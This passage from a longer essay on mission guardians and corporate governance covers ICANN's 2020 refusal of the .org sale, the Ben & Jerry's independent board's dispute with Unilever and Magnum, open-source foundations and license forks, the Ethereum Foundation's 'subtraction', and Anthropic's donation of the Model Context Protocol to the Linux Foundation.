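PIR's contract required ICANN's consent to a new owner, and ICANN could not unreasonably refuse. Clarivate notes that ICANN routinely approved such requests. But ICANN was also a California charity, supervised by the state's attorney general, whose office later negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring. The attorney general at the time, Xavier Becerra, subpoenaed ICANN in January 2020.

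On April 15, Becerra wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". He pointed out that PIR would have to pay taxes and repay its loan within five years, yet Ethos had not identified the new services meant to bring in the money. He also asked why the Internet Society had not invited competing bids, and promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits. The letter reached ICANN hours before its board was due to decide, and the board put off the vote, according to CircleID's *The .ORG Acquisition Delayed Following California's Attorney General Letter to ICANN* (2020).

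The board refused its consent on April 30. It explained in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) that the loan would benefit the buyers and sellers but not PIR or its customers. It did not trust the Stewardship Council to be independent, because PIR's own board would have to approve the council's members. The new promises would also make ICANN responsible for policing PIR's relations with its customers, which PIR had managed for years as a nonprofit. Nobody had shown why PIR could not try Ethos's ideas for new services without being sold.

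Ethos called the decision "a dangerous precedent", as Murphy (2020) reported in *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*. Ethos had some reason to complain, because ICANN had removed the price cap itself and then refused a buyer who offered to restore a limit for several years. Only weeks earlier, ICANN had also been suggesting improvements to Ethos's promises, a sign that approval was still possible.

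It is hard to know whether ICANN would have refused without Becerra's letter. The board described the letter as one reason among several, and it had already sent PIR three rounds of questions about the deal. The board was also waiting for the authorities in Pennsylvania, where PIR was incorporated, to decide whether PIR could become a for-profit company. But the letter made approval much riskier, because it would have meant defying an official who could take ICANN to court.

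Nonprofit status did not stop the Internet Society from agreeing to a sale that would have taken .org out of nonprofit hands. It restricted how the society could spend the billion dollars, but the society had many good uses for the money. A charity with a broad mission can be tempted by money as much as a company can, and its directors may feel more comfortable accepting because they will not keep any of it. The sale failed because the Internet Society needed somebody else's permission and did not get it. The Empowered Community had no vote, since its powers do not cover contracts with registries.

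Some people who disliked the sale were also uneasy about how it ended. The American government had given up control of the root so that no government would be in charge, and less than four years later a state official was telling ICANN what it must do. One critic argued that giving in to him would undermine ICANN's independence. A reply in CircleID (2020) agreed that repeated government interventions would be harmful, but said the best way for ICANN to avoid them was to take its public-interest charter seriously. On that view, the board should have rejected the sale before anyone had to intervene.

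The refusal kept PIR a nonprofit, but it did not restore the price cap. PIR's contract runs until 2029, with a presumption that ICANN will renew it. PIR has no outside investors pressing it to charge more, although the Internet Society still relies on PIR's income.

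## Ben and Jerry's independent board, 2000 to today

The Internet Society could lawfully have turned down $1.13 billion for .org, because a charity may put its mission ahead of money. A company with shareholders is less free to give up profit, as the owners of the classified-ads site craigslist learned in 2010.

### The craigslist case and the law that followed

Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster owned most of craigslist and ran it largely as a public service. The site charged for job ads in some cities and for apartment listings in New York, and almost everything else was free. eBay bought 28.4 percent of the company in 2004 and launched a competing site in the United States in 2007. Newmark and Buckmaster then adopted a "poison pill", which would have diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They also issued new shares, which cut the stake to 24.9 percent. They said they wanted to protect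 craigslist's culture from eBay after their deaths.

In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Delaware's Court of Chancery canceled both measures. The judge wrote that directors of a for-profit corporation must promote its value for the benefit of stockholders, and that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that". He did not order craigslist to charge for more ads, and eBay had not asked him to. Directors can usually give up some profit if they say it will pay off in the long run. The measures failed because Newmark and Buckmaster openly said that profit was not their aim and used that to justify weakening another shareholder.

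Delaware's 2013 law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) made such a defense possible. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that managers of an ordinary company can get away with modest, subtle or occasional sacrifices of profit, while a PBC's managers can make large, open and lasting ones. A PBC's directors could give profit a weight of only 20 percent. A court will uphold their decision if they were well informed and had no personal interest in it, and if some sensible person might have agreed with them.

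The 2013 public benefit corporation law only permits directors to sacrifice profit, and investors normally choose the directors. Since 2020, a simple majority of shareholder votes can turn a public benefit corporation back into an ordinary company. Ben & Jerry's tried something stronger in 2000, when it got directors whom its owner could neither choose nor dismiss.

### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They sold shares to the public in 1984 but kept control through a class of stock with extra votes. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50 percent from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought the business for $326 million.

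Vermont law did not force the directors to accept the highest bid, though people often cite the sale as proof that the law requires this. Since 1998 it had expressly allowed directors of listed companies to consider employees, suppliers, the community and the possible benefits of staying independent.

To win the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual division of power:

| Subject | Independent board | Unilever |
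|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Nine of 11 | Two, one of them for the chief executive |
| Chief executive | A right to be consulted | The power to appoint |
| Social mission | Primary responsibility | A duty not to obstruct the board |
| Brand | Could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's integrity | No power to overrule such a finding |
| Donations | Divided the money among charities | Had to keep paying for at least ten years |
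| Finances, staff and operations | No direct control | Control through the chief executive |

According to Fried and Reiter, the nine independent directors elected their own successors by majority vote, and only a majority of them could ask for one to be removed. Van den Hoek (2025) writes in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that each departing member instead named a replacement. In both accounts, the directors chose their successors and the owner had no vote.

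The board had a strong right to object but very little ability to act, because everyone who made the ice cream, signed the contracts or ran the website worked for a chief executive chosen by Unilever.

For two decades the arrangement worked, at least in public. The company released ice cream flavors in support of progressive causes. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, the directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. The directors and Unilever argued often, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but they settled their disputes in private.

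### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under license since the late 1980s. His license also covered territories that Israel has controlled since 1967, including the West Bank. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in those territories. In July 2020 the board, then chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan for ending them. A few months later the company amended the license to cover only the State of Israel, but Zinger kept selling in the territories. He had little choice, because Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers based on location.

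On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022, and that its ice cream would no longer be sold in the territories. It also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", a sentence the chief executive had inserted against the board's wishes. The board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position and accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement.

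More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six, including Florida, Texas and Illinois, ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's state fund, which held $111 million of Unilever stock, also sold. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) puts the total at almost $1 billion. Zinger sued both companies in the United States, and customers filed two class actions in Israel. The investor Nelson Peltz, who was buying Unilever shares, advised the company's chief executive to end the boycott and joined its board in July 2022.

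Unilever had already bypassed the independent directors. In June 2022 it settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to run the business in Israel and the territories under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. He did not get the English trademarks, but he no longer needed his license renewed.

### Five years of lawsuits

The board sued Unilever that July. The merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage, which a plaintiff must normally show to get an injunction. In August a federal judge nevertheless found that the board had not shown such damage, and refused to block the transfer.

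The parties settled in December 2022. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose because they supported a wider boycott of Israel, and an arbitrator ruled that the rejection was reasonable.

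In November 2024 the board sued again. It accused Unilever of withholding the money and of blocking four attempts to speak publicly about Israel and the war in Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had also suppressed criticism of President Donald Trump and had removed the chief executive, David Stever, in March 2025 for supporting Ben and Jerry's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said Stever had resigned voluntarily. Greenfield quit in September 2025, after 47 years, saying that the independence Unilever had promised was gone.

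Unilever also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in June 2025, saying the trustees had resisted an audit. Unilever had guaranteed its donations for only ten years, so they had been voluntary since 2010.

### How the owner replaced the board

In December 2025 Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream business as a separate listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. As it took over, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year limit on the independent directors, who were supposed to restrain the owner. The limit counted years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of business integrity. The remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing, which left only the owner's two appointees.

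The board's control over its own membership was only a contractual promise, and the owner was able to act first and leave the directors to challenge it in court afterwards. Van den Hoek, writing before the owner acted, thought that this control had proved "surprisingly resilient", much more so than Unilever's other contractual promises, which was a fair reading of the first 25 years.

On August 21, 2026, the judge dismissed seven of the suit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He concluded that the agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names. The inability to sue on the company's behalf is a serious weakness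 for a board whose main power was to object. ICANN avoided this problem in 2016 by agreeing in its bylaws that its community could take it to court.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, describes their long experience in fields such as civil rights, free speech and environmental justice. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reports that the company also signaled it would replace its foundation. The foundation had warned in July that it might not be able to keep operating, while Magnum insisted it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

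Cohen says Magnum appointed the new directors improperly and is undermining the social mission's independence. A company spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement. In June, according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026), Cohen accused Magnum of stopping the brand from criticizing Trump, and Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice". The new directors' résumés suggest that Magnum did not just pick people uninterested in activism. Their independence will be easier to judge when they want to say something Magnum would rather they didn't.

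Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. In September, Magnum accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

### Fried and Reiter's case against permanent guardians

Fried and Reiter treat the independent directors as the first example of mission guardians who could override investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only other companies they know of with such guardians and a mission that could conflict sharply with profit.

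Critics usually say that mission guardians will do too little. Founders, investors and employees who own shares all want the company to grow, and guardians who have to work with them every day will gradually give in. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen, but they think guardians may also do too much.

Fried and Reiter start from how investors control ordinary directors, whom they can dismiss and whose pay they can tie to the share price. Neither method works for guardians. Nobody can measure "benefit to society" well enough to pay someone for producing it, and a guardian whom investors could dismiss at will would soon work for them. So companies make guardians independent and hope they will use their judgment well. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals". These guardians can adopt an eccentric reading of the mission, pursue a personal cause or badly misjudge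 how others will react, without losing money or their seats if they are wrong.

Fried and Reiter consider the arrangement successful if guardians advance the mission, even if they cost investors money. They use the term "double trouble" for guardians who hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They find this at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end a license, and Zinger ended up with permanent rights. OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he returned within days and most of those directors left.

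They also think the danger grows with time. A founder can choose sensible guardians but can't control whom those guardians and their successors will choose. The first independent directors in 2000 came from the company's existing board, and nobody then expected their successors to fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

For these reasons they prefer guardians whom a large majority of investors can remove, as at Anthropic. They expect this power to act mostly as a deterrent, because guardians who know they can be removed for going too far will try not to. They don't expect investors to use it when guardians are responding to a real danger to humanity, partly because investors would fear public anger or government intervention. They admit that the power weakens guardians, and they do not claim to know whether society would be better off without permanent guardians at OpenAI.

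The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes. Readers should keep this in mind when weighing the paper's account of the directors' motives.

### What the decision cost Unilever

The paper emphasizes that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. This is true, but it doesn't show how much of the loss the board caused.

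The most specific figure for Unilever's loss in market value is almost $10 billion within a short period in July 2021. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results around the same time. They cite a news report on the share price drop from July 22, three days after the announcement, whose headline attributed the drop to rising commodity prices. The shares fell by as much as 6 percent. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so a 6 percent fall equals $9 billion, nearly the whole loss.

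Gioino gives a larger figure, a fall of between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. That period includes January 2022, when investors learned that Unilever had offered £50 billion for the consumer health business of the drugmaker GSK. Many of them hated the idea, and the shares dropped about 7 percent in a day. The failed bid also explains the chief executive's decision to retire, announced in September 2022, at least as well as the Ben and Jerry's dispute does.

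The costs that clearly came from the board's decision are much smaller. The 2022 settlement committed Unilever to $5 million for charities and at least $20 million for almonds. Unilever also paid lawyers in two countries, and its executives spent much of their time on a brand that brought in a small part of its sales. The states sold their holdings because of the boycott, but $1 billion is less than 1 percent of Unilever's value, and other investors bought the securities. The dispute may also have lowered the share price, but Fried and Reiter do not compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies between the announcement and the results, which is how one would estimate the effect.

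The guardians imposed costs on an owner that could not easily stop them, but nobody has shown that those costs ran into the billions. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper's introduction suggests.

### Three companies

Two failures among three companies is weak evidence that such arrangements usually fail. If only a quarter of them failed, the chance of seeing at least two failures in a sample of three would still be about 16 percent. Ben & Jerry's also went 21 years without a public breakdown, longer than many companies survive.

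The failures may also have had different causes. Ben & Jerry's directors had a narrow set of powers, while OpenAI's had full control of the business. Ben & Jerry's directors arguably failed because they had too little power. Unilever could defeat their decision only because it controlled the contracts and the company's assets in Israel. If the board had controlled the trademarks outright, it could have let the license lapse. Investors would have suffered, but the mission, as the directors saw it, would have succeeded. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about winning.

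It is also unclear whether the directors exceeded their mandate. Fried and Reiter say they did, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and philanthropy, and is described in its articles as "nonpartisan". But the same articles mention eliminating injustice in "international communities", and the board had an explicit right to object to uses of the trademark. Abbe's statute for Zeiss caused fewer arguments of this kind because it promised workers specific things, such as six days' paid leave.

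### Foundation-owned companies as counterexamples

The Novo Nordisk Foundation chooses its own board members, investors cannot remove them, and Novo Nordisk has prospered for decades. Many companies have owners like this, and there would probably be more disasters among them if unaccountable guardians were very dangerous.

Fried and Reiter reply that such foundations need their companies to make money. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for research out of dividends, and the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey pays for a school, so their guardians want roughly what other shareholders want. Companies such as Bosch and Patagonia have missions that may reduce their profits, but they have no outside investors to object.

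This is a good answer, although it narrows the argument. Guardians whom nobody can remove are evidently a problem only when combined with outside investors and a mission that conflicts with profit. Even in the aligned cases, interests can conflict more than the paper implies. In 2002, after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court and local people protested, the Hershey trust gave up a sale of the company for more than $12 billion that would have made other shareholders a lot of money.

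### Whether removable guardians would be strong enough

Fried and Reiter's preferred structure depends on investors leaving guardians in place when the danger is real. Investors may have good reason to remove the guardians, even if they agree with them about the facts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $300 billion has a new product that would add $50 billion to its value. Everyone involved believes the product has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt the company and cost the public $2 trillion. Investors have a 95 percent chance of gaining $50 billion and a 5 percent chance of losing $300 billion. If the company goes ahead, they gain $32.5 billion on average, while the public loses $100 billion on average. Investors can't lose more than their shares are worth, so they would want to remove a guardian who blocked the product, even though the guardian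 would be right to block it.

Fried and Reiter suggest that fear of public anger might hold them back. That fear would work best when outsiders can see the danger, but guardians are most useful when only people inside the company can see it.

The events of December 2025 also make the distinction between permanent and removable guardians less clear. Ben & Jerry's directors were supposed to be permanent, but their owner removed them within weeks by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter point out that the legality of this is still in dispute, and that Unilever had acted for more than four years as if it could not be done. But an owner can in practice remove guardians who cannot quickly get a court order against it, whatever the terms of their contract.

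Another possibility is to let a public official, such as an attorney general or Denmark's foundation supervisors, remove guardians who abuse their position. Such officials can be slow, busy or open to political pressure, as Fried and Reiter warn in discussing OpenAI, but they do not profit when a company drops its mission. As an ordinary for-profit company, Ben & Jerry's had no such supervisor, so only the directors and the owner could enforce the agreement when they fought over it.

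## Open-source foundations and Ethereum, 2014 to today

An open-source license lets anyone copy a program's code, change it and publish the result, so people who are unhappy with those in charge can start a fork, an independent copy under new management. Ben & Jerry's directors, by contrast, could not take the business with them when they fell out with its owner. Some companies have gone beyond open licensing and handed a project they created to a neutral foundation.

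### What a company gives up

A company that creates an open-source project usually starts out controlling its trademark, its copyright, its governing seats and its releases.

The trademark matters a good deal when users rebel. A fork can copy the code but not the name, so its backers have to persuade people to install something they have never heard of. Once a foundation owns the trademark, the original company must follow the same rules for using the name as its rivals.

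A copyright owner can publish the next version on stricter terms, but can't withdraw the license from versions already released, and forks start from those. Many companies ask outside contributors to sign an agreement that lets the company relicense their work. A foundation may instead let contributors keep their copyright, so that no single owner can change the terms for all the code. This gives less protection if the license is permissive, because anyone can then build closed products from the code, including the original company, although it can't use the project's name for them.

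A foundation can also limit how many governing seats one company's employees hold. Release decisions are harder to give away because they tend to stay with the people who know the code well enough to judge a change. At first, most of those people work for the company that wrote it.

In the formula given earlier, G < pL + R, a possible fork makes R larger, because a company that breaks its promises may lose users and unpaid outside programmers. But the threat is weak unless somebody will pay engineers to maintain the fork for years and users can switch to it without rebuilding their systems.

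### Kubernetes, and three companies that kept control

In 2014, Google released Kubernetes, which runs programs across large numbers of computers. A year later it gave the project to the new Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after software many companies share. The Linux Foundation holds the trademark, and companies may call a product certified Kubernetes only if it passes tests. Contributors elect a seven-member steering committee, and no more than two members may work for the same employer.

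Google had good commercial reasons to give Kubernetes away while keeping its data centers. Amazon was far ahead in renting out computing power, and customers who built their systems with Amazon's own tools would have found it hard to leave. Customers who used Kubernetes could move to Google more easily. Amazon and Microsoft might never have adopted a tool that Google controlled, but by 2018 both were selling Kubernetes services.

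Google was more reluctant to give up control of Istio, which manages traffic between programs, than it had been with Kubernetes. It had created Istio with IBM and Lyft, and IBM expected it to go to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, as Kubernetes had. In 2020 Google instead put the Istio trademark into a new organization it had set up. IBM complained publicly, and Google handed Istio to the foundation in 2022.

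Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis were in a different position, because the software was their business. They gave away the basic code and charged for extra features or for running it for customers. Cloud companies, above all Amazon, could run the same code for their own customers without owing them anything. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, promised in 2018 never to change the license on the open code of its search engine, and Redis made a similar promise that year. But both companies kept their trademarks and the right to publish new versions under different licenses, so nobody could hold them to their promises.

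| Software | License tightened | Fork | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch (Elastic) | January 2021 | OpenSearch, 2021 | Added an open-source license in August 2024 |
| Terraform (HashiCorp) | August 2023 | OpenTofu, 2023 | Kept the new license; IBM completed its purchase of the company in February 2025 |
| Redis (Redis) | March 2024 | Valkey, 2024 | Added an open-source license in May 2025 |

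The new licenses made it illegal or impractical for competitors to sell the software as a service. Amazon had the resources to maintain OpenSearch largely by itself, and it didn't move the project to the Linux Foundation until 2024. Smaller companies that depended on Terraform pooled their engineers to start OpenTofu. Amazon, Google and Oracle were backing Valkey about a week after Redis announced its license change.

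Elastic and Redis only partly reversed their license changes. They added the AGPL, an open-source license that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the changes. The AGPL is stricter than the licenses they had dropped, and both companies could still change the terms of later versions.

The forks only partly explain these reversals. Both companies argued that the restrictive licenses had worked, because the cloud companies now maintained their own copies under other names. Redis admitted, though, that the change had hurt its relations with its community. A company can lose users and goodwill when its software is forked, but the fork can also remove the competitor it most wanted gone.

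Google gained more from wide adoption of Kubernetes than it could have from controlling it, while control of Elasticsearch was most of what Elastic had to sell. Google's better record therefore does not prove that it had better principles.

### The Ethereum Foundation's money

A foundation has been in charge of Ethereum from the beginning, and it now says it wants to become less important. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. It also runs programs that people store on it, and its currency is ether. Vitalik Buterin proposed the idea in 2013. The Ethereum Foundation, based in Switzerland, raised money by selling ether in 2014, and the network started the next year.

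The foundation received roughly 6 million ether, equal to about 10 percent of the amount sold, according to Unlock Blockchain. That was about 8 percent of the 72 million ether that existed at launch. The foundation now holds around 0.16 percent of the supply, a figure the research firm Four Pillars also gives. That is about 190,000 of some 121 million ether, so the foundation has parted with roughly 97 percent of its original holding.

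Much of this was ordinary spending, since the foundation had to pay programmers and had little other income. Still, its share is too small to dominate a network in which the right to add to the ledger depends on how much ether one deposits. The events of 2016 had already shown that its influence did not come mainly from its coins.

### The reversal of the DAO theft

In spring 2016, thousands of people put about $150 million worth of ether into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, with no managers in the usual sense. In June, someone exploited a flaw in the program and took 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules delayed any withdrawal for several weeks, which left time to act.

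The obvious remedy was to change Ethereum's software so that the ledger returned the money to the investors. Many users objected that this defeated the purpose of a ledger nobody could alter. The foundation could not order anyone to install the change, and it left the choice to users. But its programmers wrote the most widely used version of the software, so they had to choose its default setting. They relied on an informal poll, weighted by ether holdings, in which about 87 percent of the vote favored the reversal, although the voters held only around 5 percent of all ether. The software then made the reversal unless an operator opted out.

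Most of the network switched on July 20. Those who refused kept running the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic and worth a small fraction as much as Ethereum. The foundation kept the name Ethereum for the version it supported. Buterin and several colleagues had lent their names to The DAO as "curators", so they were not impartial.

The dissenters could leave and keep their holdings, which Novo Nordisk's minority shareholders cannot do. The foundation had no formal power to decide the matter, but having the best-known programmers, the default setting and the name was enough for it to prevail.

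By 2018, the informal power to change Ethereum's ledger had become much harder to use, even for a founder. In November 2017, a user accidentally froze about 514,000 ether in wallets made by Parity, a company co-founded by Gavin Wood, one of Ethereum's founders. Parity's supporters proposed a rescue in 2018 similar to the earlier reversal, but users objected, and the money is still frozen.

A split would also be messier today than in 2016. Ethereum now carries roughly $157 billion in stablecoins, tokens that companies promise to redeem for ordinary money, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum breakaway developers turn a funding gap into a fight*. A fork would copy every token, but an issuer holding one dollar in the bank for each token can redeem only one of the two copies. The issuers' choice of which copy to redeem would probably decide which version of Ethereum survived, so dissatisfied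 users can still leave but cannot take the network's most valuable assets with them.

### Subtraction and the walkaway test

The foundation calls shrinking its own role "subtraction". Ethereum Foundation (2025) explained in February that this does not mean doing less for its own sake, and that the foundation should not dominate every part of Ethereum. But power within the foundation was still concentrated. A month earlier, Buterin had written on X that he was the one choosing its new leadership, and would be until it had a proper board.

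The fullest statement is the mandate the Ethereum Foundation (2026) published in March. The mandate's goal is for Ethereum to pass what Buterin calls the "walkaway test", which requires that its protocol and core applications would keep working and evolving even if the foundation and today's core developers "disappeared tomorrow". IQ.wiki's *EF Mandate* dates Buterin's first use of the phrase "walkaway test" to January 2026.

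Under the mandate's "Only-EF Rule", the foundation does critical work that nobody else can or will reliably do, and it hands over a task as soon as a suitable group can manage it. The mandate also bars it from building consumer apps, certifying projects or promoting the price of ether. The foundation acknowledges that it cannot force changes to the protocol. Projects that want its support must pledge never to change their open-source license, the promise that Elastic and Redis broke.

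These limits are clearer than most mission statements, but the foundation decides whether it is meeting them. It judges which work is critical and who is ready to take it over. The work it may keep includes protocol upgrades, long-term research and crisis coordination, which give it the most influence. The foundation signed the mandate and recorded it on the blockchain, so nobody can quietly edit it. But the foundation could publish a new one, and the mandate gives outsiders no power to object.

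The walkaway test is hard to apply in advance. The network would very likely keep running without the foundation, because other people operate the computers. Whether it would keep evolving depends on who would pay for development and settle disagreements, and nobody can be sure of that until the foundation leaves. Like the March of Dimes, the foundation has set a goal but no date for reaching it.

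### The spending rule

*Ethereum Foundation Treasury Policy* (Wang, 2025) set yearly spending at 15 percent of the treasury, to fall roughly in a straight line to 5 percent over five years. Hsiao-Wei Wang was then one of the foundation's two executive directors.

A falling percentage of a shrinking treasury cuts the budget faster than the percentages suggest. Suppose the treasury starts at 100, earns nothing, and the price of ether stays the same:

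| Years since the start | Share spent | Amount spent | Treasury left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15.0 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 13% | 11.1 | 74.0 |
| 2 | 11% | 8.1 | 65.8 |
| 3 | 9% | 5.9 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 7% | 4.2 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 5% | 2.8 | 52.9 |

The share spent falls by two-thirds, but the amount spent falls by 81 percent. More than half of the money is still there at the end. The 5 percent baseline is meant to preserve it, because an endowment might last indefinitely at that rate of spending. Rosenwald's trustees had to spend everything by a deadline, whereas Wang wrote that the Ethereum Foundation "is here to stay for a long time".

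The policy also governs sales of ether, which traders used to watch nervously. The foundation aims to hold two and a half years of spending in ordinary currency or its equivalent. At annual spending of 15 percent of the treasury, that comes to 37.5 percent. If the treasury were worth $800 million, the target would be $300 million. If the foundation held only $240 million in such assets, it could plan to sell up to $60 million of ether over the next three months. In February 2026 it added another source of income when it began staking about 70,000 ether, more than a third of its holdings, which means depositing the ether to help run the network in return for rewards.

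The board and management can revise all these numbers. The policy gives outsiders something to check, but no way to insist on it.

### What changed in 2026

The foundation had been talking about subtraction for years before it made large cuts. The Defiant reported Buterin as saying that it was reducing its 2026 budget by about 40 percent. The table above shows a first-year cut of only 26 percent, so either the foundation moved faster than planned or the value of its ether had fallen. Wang's policy had also promised to increase support when markets were weak.

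On June 23, the Ethereum Foundation parted with 54 people, about 20 percent of its staff, according to its own *The EF’s new structure* (2026). Its remaining work now falls into areas such as the protocol, users and institutions. Both executive directors also left, Tomasz Stańczak in February and Wang in June, when she also left the board. The foundation's *Organizational* page lists four board members as of July: Buterin, president Aya Miyaguchi, the pseudonymous security researcher pcaversaccio, and a Swiss lawyer.

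Former employees set up new organizations to do some of the foundation's work. Five senior researchers founded Ethlabs, which focuses on making the network faster and more useful to financial institutions. Ethereum Institutional (2026) took over the outreach to such institutions that the foundation had been doing for a year. Both got money from Joe Lubin, an Ethereum co-founder, and from Bitmine and Sharplink, two listed companies whose main business is owning ether.

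Bitmine held about 5.7 million ether in June, according to The Block's *Bitmine, SharpLink and Joe Lubin back Ethlabs nonprofit* (2026). That is close to what the foundation received at launch and about 30 times what it has now. CryptoSlate reports that Ethlabs' backers can demand quarterly reports and audits but do not control its research. They can presumably stop funding it, though, and they want the price of ether to rise, which the foundation had avoided making a goal. Ethlabs calls ether a "store of value" and plans to study its properties as money.

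### Whether the foundation withdrew too far

Trent Van Epps, who coordinated protocol work at the foundation until April 2026, argued in June that the foundation had made clear it should not be Ethereum's only center of power but had not made clear who should take over its responsibilities. Crowdfund Insider's *Former Ethereum Foundation Insider Flags Potential Funding Crisis* reports that he warned of a "slow-burning funding crisis" that could arrive within three to nine months. A program that supported the teams writing Ethereum's software had just ended, and the foundation was cutting back. He estimated that the core work costs about $30 million a year.

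Marc Zeller, whom CryptoSlate quotes, was calmer and expected other people to pick up the work if the foundation ran into trouble. There is certainly money available, since Bitmine reported about $258 million a year in staking revenue, more than eight times Van Epps's estimate. But everyone who uses the protocol benefits from its maintenance, so each large holder has a reason to let somebody else pay. Dankrad Feist, another participant in the debate, blamed poor management and said the people leaving still believed in the foundation's strategy.

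Some Ethereum supporters objected more to the foundation's new direction than to the size of its cuts. Under Stańczak the foundation had courted businesses, and a critic quoted by DL News called the mandate "a 180" from that approach. A foundation that gives up power loses the ability to do things that some of its supporters want.

### Whether it still leads

Other critics complain that the foundation has given up little control. *The Ethereum Foundation Has Lost Its Way*, an opinion piece, describes a centralized organization with a director, a treasury, paid developers and an inner circle. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Foundation Mandate Sparks Governance Debate* reports a worry that the mandate itself gives the foundation symbolic authority. That worry is fair, because a whole industry arguing over a document meant to limit the foundation's role shows that people still look to the foundation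 for direction.

The teams that write Ethereum's software make formal decisions about upgrades on regular public calls. In November 2026 they delayed an upgrade called Glamsterdam after a security firm found that it could make some existing projects vulnerable. The Ethereum Foundation announced the delay on its blog but described it as the developers' decision. Several of the teams are independent of the foundation, although it employs some people on the calls and has helped to pay for others.

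The two complaints are compatible. The foundation can cut its budget in a year, but it cannot so easily stop people from treating Buterin's opinion as decisive. In the short run, people may still expect the foundation to lead even though it can no longer pay for much of the work. Whether the new groups gain enough standing of their own will matter more than how many people the foundation employs. If they do, large owners of ether may gain some of the influence the foundation gave up. Lubin wants several "steward nodes" to share the work, but he and the same two companies paid for two of the first ones.

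### Anthropic gives away a protocol

In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside tools, for example to search a company's files or add an event to a calendar. Without a shared standard, connecting 10 AI products to 1,000 tools could take 10,000 separate connectors. With one, each product and each tool needs to support the standard only once, for a total of 1,010 implementations.

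On December 9, 2025, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation that it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had already adopted MCP by then. The fund had 190 member organizations by May 2026 (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026). Programmers were downloading MCP's software kits 97 million times a month at the time of the donation, and more than 400 million times a month by July 2026 (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

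The rules on the Model Context Protocol website, together with statements from the Linux Foundation, show who now holds each kind of control:

| Power | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Trademark | The Linux Foundation |
| Copyright in new contributions | Each contributor, who must normally license the work under the permissive Apache license |
| The fund's budget and new projects | The fund's governing board |
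| The protocol's content | Volunteers and company employees called maintainers, with a veto for the two "lead maintainers" |
| Changes to the governance rules | Only lead maintainers can propose them; two-thirds of the core maintainers and a Linux Foundation company must approve |

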